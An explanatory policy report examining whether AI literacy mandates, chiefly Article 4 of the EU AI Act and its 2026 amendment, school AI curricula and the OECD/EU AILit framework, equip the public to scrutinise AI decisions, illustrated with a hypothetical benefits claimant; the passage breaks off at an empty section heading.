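# Does mandated AI literacy give the public a real capacity to scrutinise AI?

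## What is AI literacy, and what would public scrutiny of AI take?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a person needs to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term comes from education research and has now entered law. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI products according to their risk, has required organisations that make AI systems or use them professionally to attend to their staff's AI literacy. Some governments also require schools to teach about AI. Legal requirements like these are mandates, unlike guidance or voluntary courses. Lawmakers' reasons for these mandates include safety at work and economic benefit. They also include a democratic one, that citizens who understand AI should be better able to hold its makers and users to account. Whether a mandate can achieve this depends partly on what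 "literacy" covers and partly on what else citizens need.

### One term, three aims

The definition of AI literacy that later researchers cite most often comes from *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), by two computing researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They reviewed 150 documents, including research papers, university syllabuses and opinion polls, to find out what experts thought non-technical people should know about AI and which misconceptions those people held. They defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. It does not require the ability to code. The competencies include telling which products contain AI, explaining how the examples in a dataset affect a system's results, and recognising that people choose and tune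 the models. Long and Magerko offered the list as a starting point for discussion and did not test whether mastering it changed anyone's behaviour.

The list includes little about politics. One competency, imagining future AI, has policy-making among its purposes. The ethics competency requires learners only to identify and describe different perspectives on issues such as bias, privacy and accountability. A person could master the whole list without learning how to complain about a system or comment on a proposed rule.

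The legal definition is narrower in some ways and wider in others. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons, in the light of their rights and obligations under the Act, to make an informed deployment of AI systems and to gain awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) quotes the definition in full in its guidance, *AI literacy*. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, a deployer uses one in a professional capacity, and affected persons are the people about whom a system helps to decide. The definition includes affected persons, but it mentions only deployment and awareness, not the ability to contest a decision.

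Cabral (2025), a legal researcher at the University of Minho, draws a further conclusion from the phrase about rights and obligations. If a system falls outside the Act's risk categories, the Act gives affected persons no rights over it, so the definition has nothing to refer to. On this reading, an affected person's literacy is knowing how to use a specific set of legal rights, which is much less than being able to judge AI in general. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, argues instead that literacy matters for all risk categories, but also notes that the Act protects affected persons only indirectly.

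*Recital 20*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, lists enabling "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy. It adds that affected people should have the knowledge to understand how AI-assisted decisions will affect them. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

AI literacy covers three different aims: using AI well, judging what it produces, and taking part in decisions about it. An office worker who gets a good summary out of a chatbot is using it well. If she notices that the summary contains an invented quotation, she is judging its output. She would be taking part in decisions if she asked through her union why the firm screens job applicants with the same tool, or answered a government consultation on hiring software. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, make nearly the same distinctions, which they call contextual use, critical interrogation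 and participatory governance. They contrast "consumers" of AI, who evaluate its outputs within a frame they had no part in shaping, with "agents", who can question the frame and help to govern it. Great technical skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent in this sense. Lund and Teel believe that the three dimensions reinforce one another. That is plausible, but their argument is theoretical and they report no test of it, so it would be unsafe to assume that practice in writing prompts leads to civic activity.

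Scholars disagree about whether all three aims belong in the term. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) treats questioning outputs as part of AI literacy, because fluent text is not necessarily authoritative, but concedes that the idea of critical evaluation remains broad. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) classes critical evaluation and governance capabilities as advanced competencies that build on literacy but are not part of it. Under this narrower usage, an employer or a school could fully meet a duty to promote AI literacy without teaching anything about scrutiny.

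### From knowing something to changing something

A person has a real capacity to scrutinise AI if they can notice a problem with an AI system or its maker, find out about it, and act in a way that can change something. This takes more than judgment. It requires knowledge, skill, motivation, access to information, a channel for acting, and an institution that must respond, and scrutiny fails if any of these is missing.

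Suppose Maria applies for housing support. The benefits office uses an AI system to score each application for fraud risk, and a clerk rejects hers because the score is high. The score is wrong because the system has attached another person's earnings to her file.

Maria needs to know that software may have played a part in the refusal and that such software makes mistakes. Long and Magerko found in their review that people often do not recognise when they are dealing with AI. If Maria assumes that she filled in a form badly, she will not appeal. She also needs the skill to compare the stated reasons with her own payslips, spot the figure that is not hers, and write an objection that identifies it. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of tests and questionnaires, Verí (2026) insists on separating knowledge from skill. Someone with extensive knowledge of AI may still trust it in the wrong cases,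 while someone who understands little of the technology may check its claims carefully. Finally, Maria needs motivation, because an appeal takes time and perhaps costs a day's wages, and a claimant who expects to lose may sensibly not bother.

Even with all of this, Maria cannot show that the earnings figure is wrong unless the office tells her that it used one. Long and Magerko noted that people who face life-altering automated decisions often have no way to report an error, learn the reasons or hold anyone accountable, and that the explanation rights in EU data protection law remained hard to use in practice. The AI Act contains a newer right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's consolidated text. A person whom a decision significantly harms can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements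 of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including tools that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the core rules on these systems to 2 December 2027 and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. If Maria were refused in 2026, she would probably have to rely on other law to get an explanation.

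She also needs somewhere to take it. Article 85 of the Act, whose text appears in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take complaints "into account" when it plans its surveillance work, but it does not have to answer Maria or reverse her refusal, so even a well-prepared complaint may change nothing for her. She needs the benefits office or a tribunal to review her case afresh, with the power to overturn the score and a duty to give a decision. Officials can ignore collective action too. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes "functional empowerment", in which governments build AI that helps citizens with daily tasks, from "democratic empowerment", in which citizens help to design public-sector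 systems. It warns of "participation washing", in which officials involve people superficially without giving them real influence.

Teaching directly affects people's knowledge, skill and motivation, but it does not create rights to an explanation or staff a tribunal. However good a course is, the share of wrongly refused claimants who get redress cannot exceed the share who have the information they need, a way to challenge the decision and an institution that responds.

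No single person has to supply the whole chain, though. A welfare adviser who has seen forty similar refusals can provide the knowledge and skill that Maria lacks, and other intermediaries, such as journalists, auditors, regulators and unions, also scrutinise AI on the public's behalf. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that AI literacy is insufficient on its own because, besides users who can ask better questions, a society needs intermediaries with judgment and "institutions that make challenge consequential". Teaching AI literacy might also help indirectly, if voters who understand AI demand explanation rights and stronger regulators and so lengthen the chain. That route is slow and needs its own evidence, since a rise in test scores would not show that it works.

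### How to read the evidence

Much of the evidence on teaching is an average effect, and how far to trust it depends on the study's design. People who sign up for an AI course were probably more curious about AI to begin with, so comparing them with people who did not sign up proves little. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people, classes or schools to a programme by chance. The two groups are then alike on average, so researchers can attribute any later difference between them to the programme, allowing for chance variation.

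Legislatures rarely assign laws at random, so researchers often study mandates using difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome, such as youth voter turnout, changed in places that adopted the policy, and subtract the change over the same years in places that did not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as an unusually exciting election. The method gives the right answer only if the outcome would have followed parallel trends in both groups without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, so careful researchers check whether the trends were parallel before the law.

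Because tests differ in length and difficulty, researchers compare results by dividing the gain on each test by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.30 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62 per cent of pupils who did not take the course.

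What a course does for those who take it can differ a good deal from what a mandate does for a population. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that an AI literacy course raises test scores by 0.30 SD among pupils who are properly taught it, and that a new law requires every school to offer it. Half of the schools teach it properly. The other half, short of trained teachers, hand out a worksheet that has no effect. The average effect across the mandate is then

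0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15 SD,

which takes the middle pupil only to about the 56th percentile. This average over everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they received it, is the intent-to-treat effect, and for judging a law it is usually the figure that matters. Small trials with enthusiastic teachers tend to report something closer to 0.30. Dilution also makes an effect harder to find, since detecting an effect half as large with the same confidence takes roughly four times as many pupils. A study that finds "no significant effect" of a mandate may therefore be too small to see a real one.

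What a study measures matters as much as its design. Many studies use self-report measures, in which people rate their own ability. Verí pooled three studies that gave the same adults, 2,765 in total, both a self-rating scale and an objective test of AI knowledge. The correlation between the two was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. All three studies came from a single research programme, and the largest contains an unexplained statistical inconsistency, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the result gives no support for treating a rise in confidence as a rise in competence. In one validation study that Verí reviews, students' scores on a 20-question objective test predicted how well they performed tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. But even a good test measures only the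 early links of the chain. It doesn't measure whether anyone later checks a decision or makes a complaint, and fewer studies follow people that far.

### Foundation or gesture

Supporters of mandates see them as a foundation for democratic control. The Bundesnetzagentur repeats the recital's phrase in its own guidance, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes literacy as the "connective tissue" of AI governance, arguing that regular, practice-oriented training keeps human oversight meaningful instead of symbolic. Supporters reason that explanation rights and complaint procedures are of little use to people who do not know that a system has judged them. The public must therefore be taught, and only a legal requirement will reach people who would never volunteer to learn. This argument does not require literacy to be enough on its own, only that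 the other safeguards work worse without it.

Critics argue that organisations can meet an AI literacy duty with visible activity and tidy records while changing little in practice. Cabral, writing before the 2026 amendment, pointed out that the Act set no specific fine for neglecting staff literacy. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the amended duty does not require organisations to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lund and Teel also object that prevailing frameworks train people to be careful consumers but leave out how AI is governed. On this view, a mandate could do harm by letting governments claim to have empowered the public when they have only instructed it.

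If AI literacy mandates are a foundation for public scrutiny, their effects should persist even when they are diluted, and people who have had the required training should catch more errors and contest more decisions than similar people who have not. If the mandates are a gesture, there will be more certificates and training logs, but people will not catch more errors or make more complaints.

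## What do the AI literacy mandates require, and of whom?

The most prominent workplace mandate is Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Its first version applied from 2 February 2025, and a weaker one replaced it on 27 July 2026. Schools follow other rules, set by ministries, cities and state legislatures, which vary considerably in legal force. Neither kind of mandate is aimed at the general adult public.

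### From "ensure" to "support"

The original Article 4, a single sentence, obliged providers and deployers to adopt measures "to ensure, to their best extent", that their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In choosing the measures, an organisation had to consider how much those people already knew, where they would use the system, and on whom. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the deleted sentence beneath its replacement.

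The Act never specified what level was sufficient. It required organisations to make their best effort towards a result, so one that had tried seriously and fallen short could defend itself. In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application, tried to make the duty more concrete in its *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers*. An organisation was at least to give its people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it used, consider whether it was a provider or a deployer, work out the risks of its particular systems, and build its training on that analysis. Asking staff to read the instructions for use would often not be enough. A firm whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to warn them of risks such as hallucination, in which the model produces false statements that sound right. It did not have to test what they had learned or obtain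 a certificate.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the AI literacy duty in Article 4 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the proposal would have removed the obligation on providers and deployers and told the Commission and the member states to encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed keeping a duty on organisations, reworded in terms of "support". The final text follows Parliament's wording almost word for word. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its own negotiating position in the same month. Cuatrecasas attributes several other changes to the Council, including tighter conditions on the use of sensitive data, but credits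 Parliament with the survival of Article 4.

The European Parliament and the Council reached their agreement in May. Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council's representative committed to approving the agreed text in a letter of 13 May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

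Article 4 now has three paragraphs. The first requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before, with the same attention to their knowledge and to the context. It explicitly does not oblige anyone to guarantee a specific level of AI literacy in any individual. The second requires the Commission and the member states to help organisations meet the duty, and the Commission to publish practical examples of how to do so. The third requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, to adopt recommendations that set common objectives.

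Suppose the benefits office that refused Maria, the housing applicant whose file contained another person's earnings, shows its clerks an hour-long video about fraud scores, and half of them still believe that a high score is a finding of fact. Under the old text, a regulator could have found that the clerks' understanding was insufficient. Under the new text, it can ask only whether the office took measures to support their learning, and whether it took account of who the clerks were and of the people on whom they used the system. The second question still has some force, because a general video about chatbots would be hard to defend as training for people who decide whether a family gets housing support. But an office that chose a relevant course and kept the attendance list has probably complied, whatever its clerks learned.

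Recital 8 of the European Union's amending regulation gives the reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital says AI literacy should instead be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This reasoning has some merit, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails has little in common with a bank that scores borrowers, and little good would have come of the bakery buying a certificate out of fear of the rule. But the old text already let organisations adjust their training to context, and the Commission had already said that there were no strict requirements. The burden probably came less from the amount of training than from uncertainty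 about what would count as sufficient. The legislators could have reduced that uncertainty by defining the level for the riskier uses of AI, but they removed the required level for all uses.

Under the Act's timetable, no regulator applied the stronger wording. According to the Commission's answers, supervision and enforcement were to start at the beginning of August 2026, and the weaker text took effect about a week earlier. For almost eighteen months, organisations had a legal duty to ensure sufficient literacy, but no authority checked whether they did, so no enforcement decision shows what "sufficient" would have meant.

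### Staff are covered and the public is not

Article 4 of the Act makes organisations responsible for the AI literacy of the people who work for them. The Commission's questions and answers extended this group to contractors, service providers and clients who use an AI system on the organisation's behalf. The Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions affected persons, and recital 20 gives democratic control as one purpose of AI literacy, but neither provision obliges anyone to teach affected persons.

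The duty therefore covers the clerk who rejected Maria's application, but not Maria. The office only has to consider her, as one of the people it uses the system on, when it decides what the clerk should learn. That could help her a little, because a well-designed course for benefits clerks would cover wrongly matched records and how they affect applicants. But Article 4 does not require anyone to tell Maria even that a score exists.

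Article 4 of the EU AI Act may not cover every employee. It refers to "their staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems", and "dealing with" might describe the other persons alone or the staff as well. If it describes only the other persons, the duty covers all staff, including a warehouse worker whose shifts and performance ratings come from an AI system that only her manager operates. The Commission read the phrase more narrowly, as anyone in the organisation who deals directly with an AI system, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, also refers to people operating or using AI. On that reading, the manager gets the training and the worker does not. Article 2 allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers and allows collective agreements that go further, so a union could bargain for what Article 4 leaves out.

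The duty is otherwise broad. It applies to public authorities and companies of every size and in every sector, and to organisations outside the EU if their systems' output is used inside it. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, those built solely for scientific research, and most free and open-source systems, though not those that are high-risk or fall under particular prohibitions or transparency rules. It is less clear how the duty applies to companies that train general-purpose models, because Article 4 concerns AI systems. Cabral sets out a reading on which it reaches these companies only indirectly, through the information they owe to firms that build systems on their models.

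For the public, the Act provides only for the promotion of AI awareness and literacy. Recital 20 envisages that the Board will help the Commission promote public awareness of AI's benefits and risks and of people's rights, and that voluntary codes of conduct will advance literacy among those who develop, operate and use AI. The 2026 amendment could have turned some of this into a duty, but its new paragraphs bind the Commission, the member states and the Board to help providers and deployers meet their own obligation. The amendment's recital 8 goes no further than mentioning education, lifelong learning and affected persons, and suggesting that the authorities could take account of a European AI literacy framework for schools.

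The omission has a legal explanation. The AI Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and the EU treaties leave the content of teaching to the member states, so the Act could hardly have required schools to add a subject. It could, however, have given all affected persons the right to an explanation that Article 86 gives to some.

### Does a breach of Article 4 lead to a fine?

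For most organisations, the Act sets no specific penalty for breaching Article 4 and leaves the matter to the member states, as the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote. SAIG's online guide instead lists the duty among the obligations whose breach can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment has brought the law closer to SAIG's description for a small group of large technology companies.

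Article 99 of the Act sets the fixed amounts. Its third paragraph sets the highest fines, for prohibited practices such as certain forms of social scoring. Its fourth sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of listed obligations, including those of deployers of high-risk systems and the duty to label certain AI-generated content. Its fifth covers false information given to authorities. None of these paragraphs mentions Article 4. In 2026, Parliament and the Council added an item on duties along the AI supply chain to the list in the fourth paragraph, but they did not add AI literacy.

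Breaches of the duty can still be penalised, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties and other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act by operators, a term that includes providers and deployers. These measures may be fines, warnings or non-monetary steps, and they must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Each country sets its own penalties for breaching Article 4, so two firms with the same untrained staff could face different consequences in different countries. The Commission added in its questions and answers that a penalty would be more likely where someone could show that poor training had led to an incident. In Germany, Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*, found that the government's draft implementing law of February 2026 dealt only indirectly with the consequences of breaching the training duty.

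The exception concerns systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The amendment gave the Office exclusive competence over most systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the new Article 75c, companies under the Office's supervision can be fined up to the Article 99(4) maximum for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". On its plain wording, that includes Article 4. An AI developer that fails to train the staff running its own chatbot could therefore, in principle, be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whereas any fine for a hospital that fails to train its radiographers to use a diagnostic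 tool bought from a supplier depends on national law.

The AI Office seems unlikely ever to use this power over training alone. It does not have to impose a fine, and before finding a company in breach it must send the company preliminary findings and may accept binding commitments instead. Still, it makes sense that the companies that know most about AI can face a heavier penalty than the bakery.

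Everyone else answers to national market surveillance authorities. Several governments set these up late, and the amending regulation cites the delay as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act. By April 2026, nine member states, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), which warned that national differences could make enforcement uneven. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026 and made its telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's market surveillance authority and contact point for complaints about AI (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

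The authorities will usually learn of poor training only after something has gone wrong. The Bundesnetzagentur does not require regular advance checks of training measures, but it recommends that organisations keep good records so that they can prove their compliance at any time. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, especially if harm results. An injured person could therefore also bring a civil claim, but the AI Act creates no right to compensation, so the claim would have to succeed under national law. Maria would have to show that the clerk's ignorance contributed to the wrong refusal, and the office holds the training records that might prove it.

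A national authority that suspects a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. Someone in Maria's position can also complain, and the Office may open an inquiry based on her complaint, but neither the Office nor the national authorities have to answer her.

### The stricter duty on high-risk systems

Article 26 of the Act requires much more of deployers who use high-risk systems, for example to screen job applicants or to judge eligibility for essential public benefits. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority matters most for scrutiny, because under Article 4 alone a manager could forbid a clerk to depart from a fraud score she knows is unreliable. Article 26 requires the office to give the overseer the authority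 to act on the error.

Article 26 works together with Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, reverse or stop it. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover in every member state, because Article 99(4) lists that article.

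Two other parts of Article 26 would help affected persons directly. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of the listed stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment or benefits, must also inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. This may help Maria more than any course. She would learn from a notice on the refusal letter that software had played a part, which is the first step in scrutiny, and she would need no prior knowledge of AI to receive the notice.

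None of this applies yet. The European Union's amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, officially because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, Article 4's duty to support the development of literacy is the only training requirement the Act places on the clerk's employer.

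Some systems will be exempt for much longer under a transitional rule in Article 111. Operators of a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when a given type and model was first sold, so it also covers later copies of an unchanged design, according to recital 39 of the amending regulation. A company could buy and install a recruitment tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer or tell applicants about it, provided that the supplier first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it since. The August 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities. The rule spares firms the cost of refitting older products, but it also gives suppliers a reason to leave them unchanged.

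### What schools must teach

School requirements cover the people Article 4 omits, but only while they are young. They also vary in legal form. Some education authorities require schools to teach AI literacy for a set number of hours, some publish a curriculum that schools under their control follow, and some legislatures only instruct an official body to consider the subject.

China has a mandate in Beijing and guidelines at the national level. Beijing's education commission announced in March 2025 that the city's primary and secondary schools would provide at least eight class hours of AI education a year from that autumn. A class hour in China lasts 40 or 45 minutes, so the minimum is between five and six hours a year. Schools may teach it as a separate course or within subjects such as science and information technology. The national Ministry of Education issued guidelines for provinces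 and schools in May 2025, but these do not apply Beijing's minimum nationwide. Under the guidelines, pupils first experience AI in primary school, learn to understand and apply it in lower secondary, and do projects and more advanced work in upper secondary.

The United Arab Emirates has the mandate that covers the widest age range. In May 2025 its government approved an AI curriculum for all state schools, from kindergarten to grade 12 (roughly ages 4 to 18), starting in the 2025–26 school year. The education ministry placed it inside an existing subject on computing and design, without adding lesson hours. This makes it easier to introduce quickly than a requirement that needs new lesson time, but it displaces other material in the subject.

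India's Central Board of Secondary Education, a national school board, had offered AI as an optional 15-hour module from Class 6 and an elective subject in Classes 9 to 12. In October 2025 the education ministry announced a curriculum in AI and computational thinking for all pupils from Class 3, when they are about eight, to begin in the 2026–27 session. States run most Indian schools, so how quickly the national curriculum becomes a classroom requirement depends on the state boards.

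California law does not require schools to teach AI literacy, though it is often described as doing so. Assembly Bill 2876, which the governor signed in September 2024, directs the state's Instructional Quality Commission, the body that drafts curriculum frameworks, to consider including AI literacy when it next revises the frameworks for mathematics, science, and history and social science after 1 January 2025. The commission must also consider AI literacy in its criteria for textbooks in those subjects. The bill sets no teaching hours, ages or deadline for pupils to learn the material, and the frameworks are guidance for districts. Its definition of AI literacy does include AI's limitations, implications and ethical considerations, and placing the topic partly in history and social science leaves room for questions about power and accountability. Ohio's 2025 budget law has more force but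 covers AI use rather than AI literacy. It required school districts to adopt a policy on the use of AI by July 2026, which a district can do by writing rules about homework.

| Place | Instrument | Who is taught | Amount | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Order of the city's education commission | Primary and secondary pupils | At least 8 class hours a year | Autumn 2025 |
| China, nationally | Ministry guidelines | Primary and secondary pupils, by stage | No national minimum | May 2025 |
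| United Arab Emirates | Government-approved curriculum | State schools, kindergarten to grade 12 | Within an existing subject | 2025–26 |
| India | Ministry-announced curriculum | Pupils from Class 3 | No figure in the announcement | 2026–27 |
| California | Statute binding a state commission | No pupils directly | None | Next framework revisions after 1 January 2025 |

Even a fully binding school requirement does nothing for adults who have already left school. Neither the school mandates nor Article 4 covers a 45-year-old who does not use AI at work but whose application for housing support is scored by an AI system. A pupil who started AI lessons at eight in 2025 will reach voting age around 2035, and will then need to judge systems quite unlike those in the lessons.

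Some school authorities have meanwhile restricted pupils' use of AI. In September 2026 the two largest districts in the United States announced bans on generative AI. New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students (*Education Week*, "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?"). A district can restrict what pupils use and still teach them about AI under a literacy mandate. China's education ministry already combines the two, having published rules in 2025, alongside its guidelines on AI education, that bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own.

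A class can learn how a hiring system came to reject women's applications, or write a complaint about an automated decision, without using a chatbot. A teacher can also hand out a chatbot's printed answers and ask pupils to find the invented facts. A ban on chatbots would still deprive pupils of practice in questioning one and following up on its answers, and it would leave very little to teach in a curriculum built mainly around writing prompts.

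## Do the curricula teach people to question AI, or mainly to use it?

The main international model for AI lessons is the AI Literacy Framework (AILit) for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published on 18 June 2026. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents it as a common reference for teachers, school leaders, policymakers and the people who write teaching materials. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), makes clear that the framework is not binding. It will probably still be influential, because governments that make AI lessons compulsory need a list of things to teach, and the OECD will assess pupils' media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA tests.

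The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out AILit's four domains. In "Engage with AI", pupils learn to recognise AI in daily life and judge what it produces. In "Create with AI", they use it to develop their own ideas. "Manage AI" is about dividing work between people and machines, and "Shape AI" is about examining and improving AI systems. The domains contain 19 competences, or things a pupil should be able to do. Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each level, making 57 activities in total.

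### What the competences cover

The table sorts the competences by what a pupil mainly has to do. It also covers the 22 competences in the May 2025 review draft of the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025).

| What the pupil learns to do | Draft, 2025 | Final, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how AI works and what effects it has | 9 | 7 |
| Use AI for a task | 6 | 5 |
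| Design or improve an AI system | 2 | 2 |
| Judge AI's outputs or performance | 2 | 3 |
| Ask whether AI should be used | 2 | 2 |
| Take part in making rules for AI | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The five competences on use in the final version are exploring ideas with AI, making prototypes with it, directing a chatbot to give feedback, choosing the right kind of AI for a task, and splitting a task between people and AI. The three on judgment are deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an output, monitoring AI during a project, and testing a system against set criteria. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the copyright competence counts here as understanding, but at the intermediate level pupils also consider when to avoid AI in creative work. Moving it would change two rows by one each, but no reasonable sorting would put any competence in the last row.

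Seven of AILit's 19 competences concern using or building AI, and the other 12 concern understanding it, judging it or deciding whether to use it. Prompt-writing takes up only part of one competence. These counts don't support the charge that AILit mainly trains users. In the introduction to the German edition, the OECD and European Union also state that merely interacting with AI tools does not develop the knowledge and skills in the framework.

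The two competences on whether to use AI are narrower than they first seem. In one, pupils decide whether a task of their own, such as writing an essay, needs AI. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, the announcement on the framework's website, emphasises this, saying that refusal can be "a responsible and informed choice". But that choice belongs to the person using the tool, so Maria, the housing applicant, cannot refuse the benefits office's fraud score. The other competence, on whether a use of AI fits ethical principles, is closer to her situation because pupils consider who may benefit and who may be harmed, but its activities concern artists' styles, shopping discounts based on browsing history, and climate forecasts.

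A pupil who had mastered AILit would still be better prepared than Maria's neighbours who had never heard of any of this. She would know that AI can work unseen in the background and that systems can misclassify people, and she would be used to checking an output against a trusted source, which in Maria's case is a payslip. But she would not have learned that she could ask for an explanation, or where to appeal. In none of the 57 activities does a pupil contest a decision, write to a company or regulator, or answer a public consultation. The closest activity to civic action is a public awareness campaign on a local issue such as food waste, in which pupils use AI to write the messages.

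AILit includes 17 statements of background knowledge, and each competence lists the ones it draws on. The only one that no competence lists is the statement that AI systems differ in how transparent they are, and that it can be hard or even impossible to find out how an algorithm reached its results. That may be the most useful of the 17 for someone trying to challenge a decision.

### What changed after the draft

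The final version dropped the draft's only competence on rules, which had pupils develop and communicate guidelines for using AI. Its tasks were modest, with younger pupils making a classroom poster about fair use and older ones leading a workshop for their peers. Still, they would have practised writing a rule and defending it to others. In the final version, pupils "consult their school's guidelines" when they plan an essay, instead of writing guidelines themselves.

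The draft also had more examples of AI making decisions about people. It listed hiring, healthcare and criminal justice as areas where AI affects people's lives. In one activity, secondary pupils were to investigate how predictive AI calculates credit scores or loan eligibility, which data it uses and how it can reinforce inequality. In another, they were to compare the responsibilities of individuals and platforms for disinformation about public health. The final version omits all of these, and its corresponding knowledge statement refers to information filtering, recommendations, classifications and pattern recognition. One expectation for intermediate pupils does concern data in cases where AI makes decisions that affect others, but in the attached activity they sort animals into groups.

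The statement that AI needs public control also moved. In the draft, it was that AI systems "must be understood, audited, and regulated", and it supported the competence in the foundational domain that included the credit-scoring activity. The final version changes "must" to "should", and the interactive AILit Framework shows that the statement now supports only the last competence of the "Shape AI" domain. For that competence, pupils design a model that warns people with asthma about air quality.

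Other changes went the opposite way. Under a new expectation, advanced pupils analyse how companies and institutions build AI to serve particular interests, and who loses as a result. In another activity, they study how chatbots use flattery, character names and "streak" counts to keep people engaged. The final version also drops the draft's section on work, which stated that automation requires people to adapt and reskill. So the final version is not simply tamer, and there is no sign that anyone set out to remove the politics. Rowe attributes the revision to requests made in the consultation for a flexible, classroom-ready resource and more attention to pupils' well-being. A credit-scoring model is harder to bring into a classroom than a music app, and that alone might explain much of the change.

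### The UNESCO and Labor Department frameworks

UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students has 12 competencies, arranged in four strands and three levels. Four or five concern designing AI systems, and only one, "citizenship in the era of AI", is plainly civic. It asks students to form critical views of AI's effects on society and strengthen their sense of responsibility as citizens. AILit offers less than this under a heading of its own, but the UNESCO competency belongs to the highest level, which fewer students will reach. Students also consider whether a problem needs AI at all, as part of the problem scoping competency.

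The US Department of Labor's 2026 framework, which is for workers and the programmes that train them, is much narrower. Its five content areas are understanding AI principles, exploring uses of AI, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. Sorted in the same way as AILit, three of these are about use, one is about understanding and one is about judging outputs. None is about whether an employer should adopt a system, or what say workers should have in it. This is perhaps natural for an agency whose task is to get people into jobs, but a worker could complete the whole programme without thinking to ask why software sets her shifts.

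### Consumers and agents

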